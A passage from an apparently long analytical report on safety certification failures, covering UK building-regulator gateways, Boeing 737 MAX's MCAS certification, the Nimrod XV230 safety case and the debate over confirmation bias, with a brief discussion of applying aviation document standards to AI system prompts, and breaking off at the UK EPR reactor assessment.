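None of these figures measures false passes. An approval rate of 92 per cent could be right if 92 per cent of the designs were safe, but if only 80 per cent were, the regulator would have approved at least 12 unsafe designs in every 100 it reviewed. The regulator's regular data cover the number of applications decided, the time taken and the outcomes, but not a second review of approved designs.

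The closest thing to a later test is Gateway 3, where the regulator checks the finished work before people move in. By 1 November 2026, no new building that had passed Gateway 2 had reached it. Most Gateway 3 applications so far have been for internal refurbishment. In the latest 12 weeks, the regulator reported 42 decisions. It approved 31 applications and found the other 11 invalid, so it rejected none of those it assessed. The regulator counted invalid applications as decisions at Gateway 3 but not at Gateway 2.

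Gateway 3 may reveal that a builder departed from the approved design, or that reviewers missed a breach of the regulations. It is less likely to reveal an error in the guidance if inspectors judge the finished building by the same guidance. The regulator is also expanding its site inspections and plans to publish enforcement data. Those data would be more informative about Gateway 2 if they recorded whether each dangerous fault was already visible in the approved plans.

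## The Boeing 737 MAX: an assumption about pilots that passed certification

England has few finished buildings to check against the designs that passed Gateway 2. The record on the Boeing 737 MAX is much fuller, because several official bodies examined its certification papers after two of the aircraft crashed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first MAX in March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board.

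In both accidents, a false sensor reading set off a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had considered unwanted activation of MCAS and judged it manageable because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem.

Aircraft certification includes both flight tests and document review. The manufacturer writes the safety assessments, and the FAA reviews and accepts them. For MCAS, much depended on what those assessments contained and who read them.

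### What MCAS was for and how it worked

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737. Boeing found in early tests that these engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added MCAS, which moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to counter this tendency.

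The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, explains the original design in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019):

1. MCAS was active only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted.
2. If an angle-of-attack sensor gave a reading above a threshold, which varied with speed, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
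3. When the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If they did so and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS relied on one at a time and did not compare their readings. After the crashes, the FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, made up of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) criticised the lack of a comparison between the sensors and the lack of limits on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser.

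Boeing had designed MCAS for high speeds. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft's behaviour near a stall was also unacceptable at low speeds, and in March 2016 it decided to extend MCAS to those speeds. The change gave MCAS more power to push the nose down. The review's chairman said MCAS had evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

### The two accidents

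On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. At take-off the captain's stick shaker began vibrating the control column to warn of a stall, and the speed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots corrected it with their switches, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again. It did so more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but only partly for the last few.

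On the Ethiopian flight, the faulty left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The captain only partly reversed MCAS's first nose-down movement. After the second, the crew discussed the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and the flight data suggest they used them. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, they appear to have reconnected the motor. They made two brief corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

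MCAS largely did what Boeing had specified. It received a high reading, lowered the nose and tried again after five seconds. The central fault was therefore a specification error, as with the braking logic at Warsaw. However, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, argues that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements, which would make part of the fault an execution error. It also describes a clear execution error elsewhere, in an alert for disagreement between the two sensors that did not work as intended on the MAX.

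### Four seconds to respond

Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions about pilots, which it used for all its models:

- They would readily recognise an unwanted control movement and could override it with the normal controls.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to reduce heavy forces on the controls, for example by re-trimming.
- They would follow the procedures they had memorised in training.

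The third came almost word for word from the FAA's own guide to flight testing. FAA guidance also often allowed one second for a test pilot to recognise a malfunction and three more to begin the response. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, manufacturers seem to have turned this instruction for test flights into a design assumption about ordinary pilots. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move

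0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. The first movement on the Lion Air flight lasted 10 seconds, and at the same rate that is 2.7 degrees.

Boeing also concluded that several unwanted activations were no worse than one, because the crew would restore the trim after each. But if a pilot reversed only half of a 2.7-degree movement, the next activation would start at 1.35 degrees and end at 4.05. Using the trim switches reset MCAS, allowing it to activate again, so a crew that made a series of small corrections could end up further out of trim than a crew that made none.

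Another assumption was that pilots would treat a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser and use the cutout switches. In the accidents, the movement was not continuous, because MCAS stopped and started. The pilots also had other warnings, including a shaking control column and conflicting speed readings, which gave them reasons to use a different checklist.

### What simulators and other tests showed

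Boeing tested the pilots' response in an engineering simulator. It moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would, and its pilots noticed the trim wheel turning, the column getting heavier and the nose dropping. After the March 2016 change, Boeing repeated the evaluation in a motion simulator and kept the same hazard rating.

Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabilizer movement but not the sensor failure that might cause it. The pilots in the simulator had no stick shaker and no speed or altitude warnings, so Boeing tested an easier problem than the one the airline crews faced. The NTSB found that the written safety assessment also omitted these warnings.

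The Joint Authorities Technical Review looked for studies supporting the FAA's reaction times and found none. The three-second figure went back to 1968 guidance written for crews who watched their autopilots constantly. Manufacturers had to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second. Several FAA studies had found that private pilots could take many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. In a NASA study, working airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance allowed, even when they expected the event.

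None of those studies concerned MCAS, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that a Boeing pilot tested an MCAS scenario that was labelled "catastrophic". The response time in that scenario was 10 seconds, compared with the four seconds that had been assumed.

Three real flights also tested the assumption: the two that crashed and the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when a different crew faced the same sensor fault. That crew saw several automatic movements before using the cutout switches. They reconnected the system, saw the problem return, disconnected it again and landed safely. The NTSB found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed. Three flights are a small sample, but the assumption was supposed to hold for every trained crew.

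After the first crash, the FAA relied on pilots again. In November 2018 it ordered a revision of the flight manual that described the symptoms and told crews to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches but did not keep them off for the rest of the flight. With the motor disconnected, pilots have to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand, which gets harder as speed and the trim error increase. Members of the joint review tried Boeing's engineering simulator and found that it did not reproduce the wheel's resistance.

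A Senate Commerce Committee investigation concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during the MAX's recertification. A regulator that wants to test an assumption rather than accept it therefore has to keep the applicant out of the testing.

### The hazard rating and the safety assessment

The assumption about pilots determined the hazard rating. Manufacturers rate each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a worse rating brings stricter design requirements. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the lower rating let Boeing avoid more complex safety assessments.

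The Joint Authorities Technical Review refers to a "hazardous" rating too. The two probably apply to different conditions, since the "major" rating was for the normal range of flight. For the hazardous failure, the required probability was no more than one in ten million, or 10⁻⁷. Boeing multiplied the chance of a failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its operating range:

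10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷.

The system could then fail a thousand times as often and still meet the target. The joint review objected that the FAA had intended the one-in-a-thousand figure for choosing flight tests, not for calculating system safety.

The assessment also covered an outdated version of the design. Boeing analysed Revision C of the requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. It added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The joint review found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the assessment did not need updating.

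A separate analysis of combined failures covered the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor together with a false reading from the other. Boeing had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis did not separately cover a false reading from one sensor, which was enough to cause both accidents.

The rules for modified aircraft made this easier to miss. They required Boeing to reassess the parts it had changed and the parts those changes affected. Boeing had kept the old sensors and MCAS did not alter them, so they were in neither group. But MCAS depended on them, and the rules did not require Boeing to reassess unchanged parts that could affect a new one.

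### What reached the FAA, and who approved it

The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late in the process to influence the design. The details, including important assumptions, were in Boeing's internal coordination sheets. The description of MCAS was scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA specialists could not have learned from the submitted papers which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing had not updated the certification plans to mention the extension of MCAS to low speeds.

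The FAA delegated the review of many of the documents to Boeing employees under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, which lets a manufacturer's staff approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. The FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans, and later delegated more. It at first kept the system-safety documents related to MCAS for its own staff, but then delegated those as well.

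About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45 people, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. The joint review found signs of undue pressure on the delegated engineers, though it did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use. An engineer with a concern had to try to resolve it inside Boeing before involving the FAA's experts. According to World of Aviation, the department's inspector general later found cases in which the same engineer had worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA. An engineer in that position was unlikely to question their own design assumptions during approval.

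### Where the investigations disagree

The inspector general's timeline of the certification (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020) makes no recommendations. Its most important finding, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), is that Boeing submitted no documents to the FAA detailing the 2016 change to MCAS. The FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the people responsible for approving pilot training said they did not. The FAA then agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manuals, and the official who approved the removal was among those who had not heard of the change.

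Regulator staff who had flown in the aircraft knew things about it that were missing from the file, so a reviewer who relied on the documents knew less than they did.

The investigators differ on how much to blame Boeing's conduct and how much to blame the rules. The inspector general's second report, in 2021, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process but that weak guidance had contributed to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's lack of transparency and the FAA's "regulatory capture", meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it oversaw. The committee's senior Republicans, in a statement published by AJOT, said the process had been followed using assumptions that now needed re-evaluation.

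Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House staff replied that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the system was broken. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for modified aircraft, but it questioned compliance with several other regulations and found the documents too fragmented to settle the matter easily.

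Its members believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This is plausible for one fault in particular, which was that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that the pilot moves with the column. MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way, to change how heavy the column felt. The members thought a specialist who understood this would have demanded a separate analysis, which would probably have revealed the fault. Closer involvement was less likely to catch the problem with the assumed reaction time, because an FAA reviewer who checked it would have found that it matched the FAA's own guidance.

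| Fault | What the papers contained | Why it passed |
|---|---|---|
| More power at low speed | Missing from the certification plans and the safety assessment | Absent from the file |
| Other warnings during a sensor failure | Missing from the tests and the safety assessment | Absent, though a reader who asked about causes could have noticed |
| Reliance on one sensor | No clear account of signals and architecture | Effectively absent from the file |
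| New use of the stabiliser | Partial descriptions in several documents | Present in fragments but unexamined |
| Pilots respond at once | Stated in FAA guidance; Boeing's details stayed in internal sheets | Accepted because guidance allowed it |
| Repeated activation no worse than one | Followed from the guidance on re-trimming | Accepted because guidance allowed it |

Complete, current documents would have fixed the first three faults, or at least given a reviewer the chance to fix them. The last two would have remained because the regulator itself had published the error, as with the Class 0 rule at Grenfell.

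### Changes to the law and the safety rules

The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every warning that might accompany a failure before they assumed the crew would respond correctly. The request covered all US airliners, not only the MAX. The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing such assumptions and then revise its guidance. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had reported in 2002 that existing methods for assessing human error were unsatisfactory, so the FAA had known of the weakness for well over a decade when it certified the MAX.

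Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers' engineers can still approve designs on the FAA's behalf, but the act makes it unlawful to interfere with them or put undue pressure on them (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). The act also repeals two provisions of a 2018 law that had directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of such delegation.

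In August 2024 the FAA issued a final rule that standardised the criteria for system safety assessments, including those for flight controls. A working group had recommended such a rule in 2001, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the FAA to hurry with it and called the guidance then in use "geriatric". Consistent criteria should make an outdated or fragmented assessment easier to recognise, but they do not provide evidence about how quickly pilots react.

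### Do aviation's document standards transfer to AI?

The same certification system has been proposed as a model for AI. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) derives three rules from two aviation standards, DO-178C for flight software and DO-330 for the software tools used in certification. First, every requirement must link to evidence that the system meets it, and every part of the system must link back to a requirement. Second, an approval lapses when conditions change, unless the applicant shows that it still holds. Third, the evidence must be sufficient to prove the claim.

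Zietsman wants to apply these aviation standards to the documents that govern AI systems, such as a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model. He concedes that the standards do not work for the AI system itself, because its behaviour cannot be traced to its requirements as ordinary code can. But he argues that a reviewer can check the structure of the governing document however unpredictable the model is, because the document is a fixed text. He reports that 37 per cent of AI governance documents fell below a quality threshold in a companion study from his own research programme.

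The MAX is a good test of the argument, though it does not test DO-178C directly, since investigators concentrated on the analysis of the whole aircraft and its systems. Under the first requirement, an instruction to lower the nose again after five seconds could link perfectly to its code and to a passed test. A set of requirements is complete, in Zietsman's sense, when all such links are in place, so a complete set can still be wrong. The links might have helped with the assumptions, which Boeing kept apart from its main requirements database. If an entry for "pilots respond within four seconds" had needed a link to its evidence, somebody might have discovered that there was none, or might just have linked it to the FAA's guidance.

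The second requirement fits the MAX best. A rule that a safety assessment expires when the design changes would have flagged the assessment that stopped at Revision C. But DO-330, as Zietsman describes it, requires a new approval only if the change matters to what was certified. Someone has to judge whether it does, and on the MAX Boeing judged wrongly.

On the third, Boeing had evidence from simulator tests, but it was insufficient. To see why, a reviewer had to know what else happens in a cockpit when an angle-of-attack sensor fails. A reviewer can check that a document names its evidence without knowing this, which makes the check easier but limits the errors it can catch.

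Zietsman's contrast between predictable aircraft software and unpredictable AI also leaves out the pilots. The safety of MCAS depended on how they behaved, which no specification could determine, and the certification failed on that point. A system prompt that tells a model to ask a human before a risky action relies on the model to obey and on the human to notice a bad request. Aviation's standards could require the prompt's writer to record both assumptions, with a date and a source, but someone would still have to test them in trials.

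## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that missed the hazard

A safety case must set out its claims, assumptions and evidence together, whereas Boeing had scattered its assumptions about MCAS among many documents. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. Regulations of September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for British military aircraft.

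Between 2001 and 2005 the Ministry of Defence (MOD) and its contractors wrote a safety case for the Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He also claimed that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

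### How fuel met a hot pipe

The fire started in the right-hand No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment beside a fuel tank that should contain no loose fuel. Haddon-Cave traced the danger to three design changes:

1. About 1969, Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from one engine to another. It let the crew shut engines down in flight and restart them, according to SPE, a society of petroleum engineers.
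2. About 1979, British Aerospace added a cooling pack for new electronic equipment, which ran on hot air from the duct. BBC News reported that the duct, previously in use only for starting engines, then ran continuously at 400 to 500 degrees Celsius beside large fuel pipes.
3. About 1989, British Aerospace fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air.

Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling. According to a parliamentary account reposted by Battle Updates, a pressure-relief device in the main tank may have released fuel, which ran backwards inside the fuselage or along its outer skin. The fuel probably touched the duct at a gap between two types of insulation. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a later speech that the crew could not reach the fire and the bay had no automatic extinguisher.

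The source of the fuel remains uncertain. Haddon-Cave's second candidate was a leaking pipe coupling in the bay, and he rejected the coroner's finding on the fuel's source. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, said that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct assembly ignited the fuel. The dispute therefore matters less for judging the safety case, because anyone who had recognised the danger of the duct would have had a reason to act, however the fuel got there.

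According to the BBC, the original duct should not have been a problem, but the cooling pack made it one. That would be a specification error like the one behind Ariane 5, because the assumption that the duct would be used only briefly remained in place after its use had changed. Haddon-Cave was stricter and counted the 1969 installation as a design flaw in itself. In the pilots' forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, an anonymous contributor wrote that the aircraft did not comply with the airworthiness standard AvP 970. If so, part of the fault was an execution error, but an anonymous post is weak evidence, and the contributor concedes that some of the original clearance records are unavailable.

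### Forty per cent open

BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the MOD group that managed the fleet, was responsible for the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The three organisations were supposed to list the hazards that could destroy an aircraft, assess each one and reduce the risk where necessary.

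When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". For many of these, it did no more than vaguely recommend further work. One of them, Hazard H73, the danger of fire from the duct, carried both labels. The two groups therefore overlapped, and between 40 and 70 per cent of the hazards were unfinished in at least one respect.

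Nobody needed to read the whole list to discover this. If a reader had picked ten hazards at random from a long list, the chance of finding none that was open would have been

0.6^10 ≈ 0.006,

or less than one in a hundred.

The project team then graded the outstanding risks itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". Such grades normally combine an accident's severity and likelihood. A fire that destroys an aircraft is catastrophic on any scale, so the grade must have depended on a low estimate of likelihood. According to Army Technology, the team's leader, George Baber, told the inquest that the assessors had rated an explosion in the dry bay "improbable" and should have rated it higher.

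They had some evidence against a low estimate. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in preparation, the cooling pack's duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave said this should have been a "wake up call". A rupture was a less likely cause of the 2006 fire than an overflow or a leak, but the one on XV227 gave the team a reason to look again at a hazard whose unfinished assessment it had just inherited.

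Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* lists "success-engendered optimism" among the causes shared by the accident and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. When work on the safety case began in 2001, the type had been in service for about 32 years, but had flown with the cooling pack for about 22 and with permanent refuelling equipment for about 12, so the early years provided no information about the two together. Operations over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq also increased the demands on the fleet.

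### Signatures without reading

According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems gave its customer the misleading impression at the handover meetings that the work was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. But the customer had the reports, and its project team signed off the work without reading them carefully. The team had delegated managing the task to a relatively junior person.

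QinetiQ should have provided a second check. It sent a badly briefed representative to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and later signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team had never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case, and QinetiQ never clarified its own role. Each organisation could therefore assume that another had done the checking, as the architects, fire engineers and council surveyor did at Grenfell.

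The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* gives some reasons for the inattention. The MOD's logistics organisation had to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in five years and reorganised repeatedly, while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan created more work. Baber said he sometimes lacked supervision and had felt "abandoned" when the MOD removed a tier of command above him. A 1998 fleet review had warned that shrinking resources and growing demands threatened safety, but officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

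Haddon-Cave held that these pressures explained the personal failures but did not excuse them. The Grenfell surveyor had about 120 projects, whereas this team managed a single type of aircraft. The team could have checked the status of ten hazards in minutes, though assessing H73 properly would have taken much longer. More staff would have helped with that assessment, provided they did not also regard the safety case as a formality.

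The fault went through two of the review outcomes described earlier. At the handover, the papers showed the fault, but nobody noticed it. When the project team graded H73, someone had to address the hazard explicitly, and the aircraft stayed in service with the duct in use.

### What the reports showed and what needed an aircraft

A reader with no knowledge of aircraft could have rejected BAE Systems' work, because the claim that the task was complete contradicted the list of hazards. An engineer could have learned more from drawings of the bay. Baber told the inquest that putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw", and the designers' drawings should have shown the couplings and the pipe. To judge how serious the flaw was, the engineer would also have needed to know that the cooling pack kept the pipe hot in flight.

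Other facts required an inspection or a test. Drawings might show where two types of insulation met, but on an aircraft that had been flying for decades, somebody had to look at the duct to see how much metal was exposed. Engineers would probably have had to test the refuelling system or examine aircraft after refuelling to discover that overflowing fuel could run back into the bay.

Estimating the likelihood of a leak required maintenance records, but Haddon-Cave found that the MOD did not monitor trends in fuel leaks or analyse past failures of the ducts. A document reviewer could not have supplied this data, but could have asked what leak rate supported the word "improbable". If nobody had one, the hazard should have stayed open.

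In the lecture slides *Requirements and Safety Cases*, Johnson quotes Haddon-Cave's claim that a proper safety case would have led the MOD to deal with the fire risks, and asks, "Could safety cases achieve so much?" The claim is plausible because the duct was the ignition source whether the fuel came from an overflow or a leaking coupling, so keeping the duct cold in flight would have prevented this fire. But the MOD would have had to accept the operational drawbacks once it understood the danger. Its actual safety case named the hazard, but that was not enough to prevent the fire.

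Food safety inspectors made a similar mistake. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod case with that of a butcher whose meat caused an outbreak of food poisoning. The butcher had to write a plan identifying hazards and where he would control them. His plan claimed that meat cooled at a physically impossible speed, and it did not cover how he handled bought-in products, the cause of the outbreak. Environmental health officers missed both faults.

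### Paper safety and the MOD's response

Haddon-Cave wanted the MOD to keep safety cases but write its own, make them shorter and more relevant, and rename them "risk cases". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his reason, which was that they should be "about managing risk, not assuming safety". According to Feakins and colleagues, the MOD later considered risk cases and rejected them. The new name might have led authors to ask a different question, but BAE Systems could still have left 40 per cent of the case open, as it did with the safety case.

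Other reforms went ahead. In December 2009 the Defence Secretary announced an aviation authority for the armed forces (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). Haddon-Cave said in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013) that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. The Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod and on "Are Safety Cases Working?", an article by Tim Kelly, a leading advocate of safety cases.

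### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts that better management would be enough. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2016) notes that regulators all want acceptable risk but differ greatly in how they decide and what evidence they require. Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. If a manufacturer asks an engineer to argue that a system is safe, the engineer will collect reasons to think so and may stop there. She wants reviewers to try to show that the system is unsafe.

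The bias may spread to the regulator. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, Andrew Rae reported her view that a regulator who reads a safety case adopts the mindset of the people who wrote it. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias. If so, urging authors to be objective will achieve little, and someone else has to challenge the safety case.

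The Nimrod is a standard example in this debate. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites it to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to make the system safe. The Nimrod fits that description well, but it is a weaker example of confirmation bias. BAE Systems left hazard H73 unassessed rather than building a persuasive one-sided argument about it, and QinetiQ could not have picked up the mindset behind reports it had never opened. The bias is easier to see in the project team, which already believed the aircraft was safe and graded the hazard as tolerable.

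### Replies from other safety engineers

In 2014, Peter Ladkin answered Rae by asking why, if the bias was such a big problem, civil aviation's DERs did not "suffer from it in spades". DERs are engineers to whom the FAA delegates approvals, much as it did at Boeing. The 737 MAX has since weakened his example. It also weakens the argument against safety cases in particular, because the MAX's reviewers followed the applicant's assumptions even though there was no safety case.

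In another thread on the same list, a participant said he knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who required safety cases, and he saw no systematic difference in how assessors approached them (*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*). He did think that some rules produced bias, such as a route in the industrial standard IEC 61508 that lets developers reuse old software as "proven in use", on requirements he considered weak. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying similarly made it tempting to treat past use as evidence of safety.

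Kelly, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby defend safety cases because a written claim gives critics something to attack. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to record defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false, and answer them. For H73, a claim might have been that leaking fuel could not ignite in the dry bay. The defeater is that the duct exceeds 400 degrees whenever the cooling pack is running. Once the author had written that one line, they would have had to refute it or change the aircraft.

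A diagram in Johnson's slides shows how this can work. It sets out an argument that a spacewalk from the International Space Station is acceptably safe. One box contains the claim that the probability of a communication failure is below one in ten million per spacewalk. Another box, labelled CE1 (presumably for counter-evidence), records communication problems during the shuttle mission STS-126. A reader who sees both will want to know the basis for the one-in-ten-million figure.

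Another claim in the diagram is that astronauts are safe from "all identified hazards". A critic can check each hazard on the list, but the claim doesn't cover hazards that nobody thought of. Defeaters don't solve this problem, because somebody has to think of them too. They would have been more useful for the Nimrod, where the hazard was already on the list.

Leveson and her opponents both want safety cases to be challenged. Johnson describes a safety case as an argument that its author exposes to "adversarial challenge" and then revises, and Leveson wants reviewers to provide much the same challenge. They disagree about whether reviewers can still do so after reading a document written to persuade.

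Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept confirmation bias as a credible objection to safety cases, but reject other objections as resting on false premises, such as that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Many engineers do start earlier, but those who wrote the Nimrod's safety case started three decades after the aircraft entered service, when a serious finding could only mean an expensive modification or a restriction on flying. People in that position have more reason to hope for a reassuring answer. Feakins and colleagues see a related weakness in safety cases for AI models, which mostly justify deployment after development is over.

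### Evidence that safety cases prevent accidents

Neither Haddon-Cave's review nor the mailing-list argument establishes whether safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues point out that one could ask whether any safety activity is effective and worth its cost, and they say that nobody has answered this for most activities. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) restates the critics' claim that, in the American oil industry, requiring safety cases would lead people to conclude wrongly that a system was acceptably safe more often than prescribing specific precautions would, and the writer responds "maybe that's so".

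The Nimrod accident doesn't settle the question. It shows that a bad safety case can fail to stop an accident, but the three design changes date from about 1969, 1979 and 1989, before the MOD required safety cases. The earlier system had therefore failed to catch the same danger three times. Inquiries also give a skewed sample because they follow accidents, so they miss the safety cases that prevented one by, for example, leading someone to reroute a pipe.

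Accident rates are a poor guide where accidents are rare. Suppose an industry has one fatal accident every ten years on average, and a new rule on safety cases halves the rate. Over twenty years the expected number falls from two to one. But if the rule had no effect and accidents occurred independently, the chance of seeing one or none in those twenty years would still be

e^−2 × (1 + 2) ≈ 0.41.

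A good record over two decades would therefore be weak evidence that the rule worked. Governments also often change several things at once after a disaster. The MOD gained a new aviation authority and a new approach to managing airworthiness, so a later fall in accidents could not be credited to better safety cases alone.

There is little evidence on narrower questions either. Some researchers propose to calculate how much confidence a safety argument deserves. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report, reported little evidence that any such technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) noted that little was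 known even about what safety experts thought of assurance cases, although standards for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste already recommended them.

Leveson's advice to reviewers would be easier to test, using the kind of experiment that has compared methods of reading requirements documents. A regulator could give two groups of engineers the same safety case from a past project, ask one group whether the argument was sound and the other how the system might kill someone, and count the known hazards each group found. The Nimrod reports would suit this test if the grade for H73 were removed.

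## The UK EPR reactor: a design fault found on paper

The Nimrod's safety case came too late for anyone to change the design cheaply. Britain's nuclear regulators can avoid this problem with new reactors because, under the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process they set up in 2007, they examine a design before anyone commits to building it. The first design to pass was the UK EPR, a pressurised water reactor from the French companies EDF and Areva, according to ONR's *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment* (2012). Before the design passed, the regulators found that its control and safety systems depended too much on each other, and the companies changed it.

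HSE's Nuclear Directorate, which began the safety review, became the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in April 2011, before the review ended.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

GDA covers the reactor design and leaves the site and the operator to a later licensing stage. It has four steps, and the EPR started the first in July 2007. According to ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013), the lead assessor examined the companies' safety claims in Step 2, the arguments behind them in Step 3 and the evidence in Step 4. A claim might be that the reactor will shut down whenever it has to. The argument might be that two different systems can each shut it down, and the evidence would be design documents and test records for both.

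Assessors read a planned sample of the documents and compare the design with HSE's Safety Assessment Principles, which describe in general terms what a nuclear plant should achieve. A designer may depart from a principle if it offers a convincing alternative argument. An assessor with a doubt can send a technical query or raise a regulatory observation. The most serious concerns become regulatory issues, which can block approval. A design that passes receives a Design Acceptance Confirmation, which is valid for ten years. Safety-related construction of the reactor's central buildings may not begin without one.

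### How one fault could disable two systems

A reactor's control system runs the plant under normal conditions. Its safety system takes over when something goes wrong, for instance by shutting the reactor down. Because the control system can itself fail, the two systems should not fail together. Regulators call this the independence principle.

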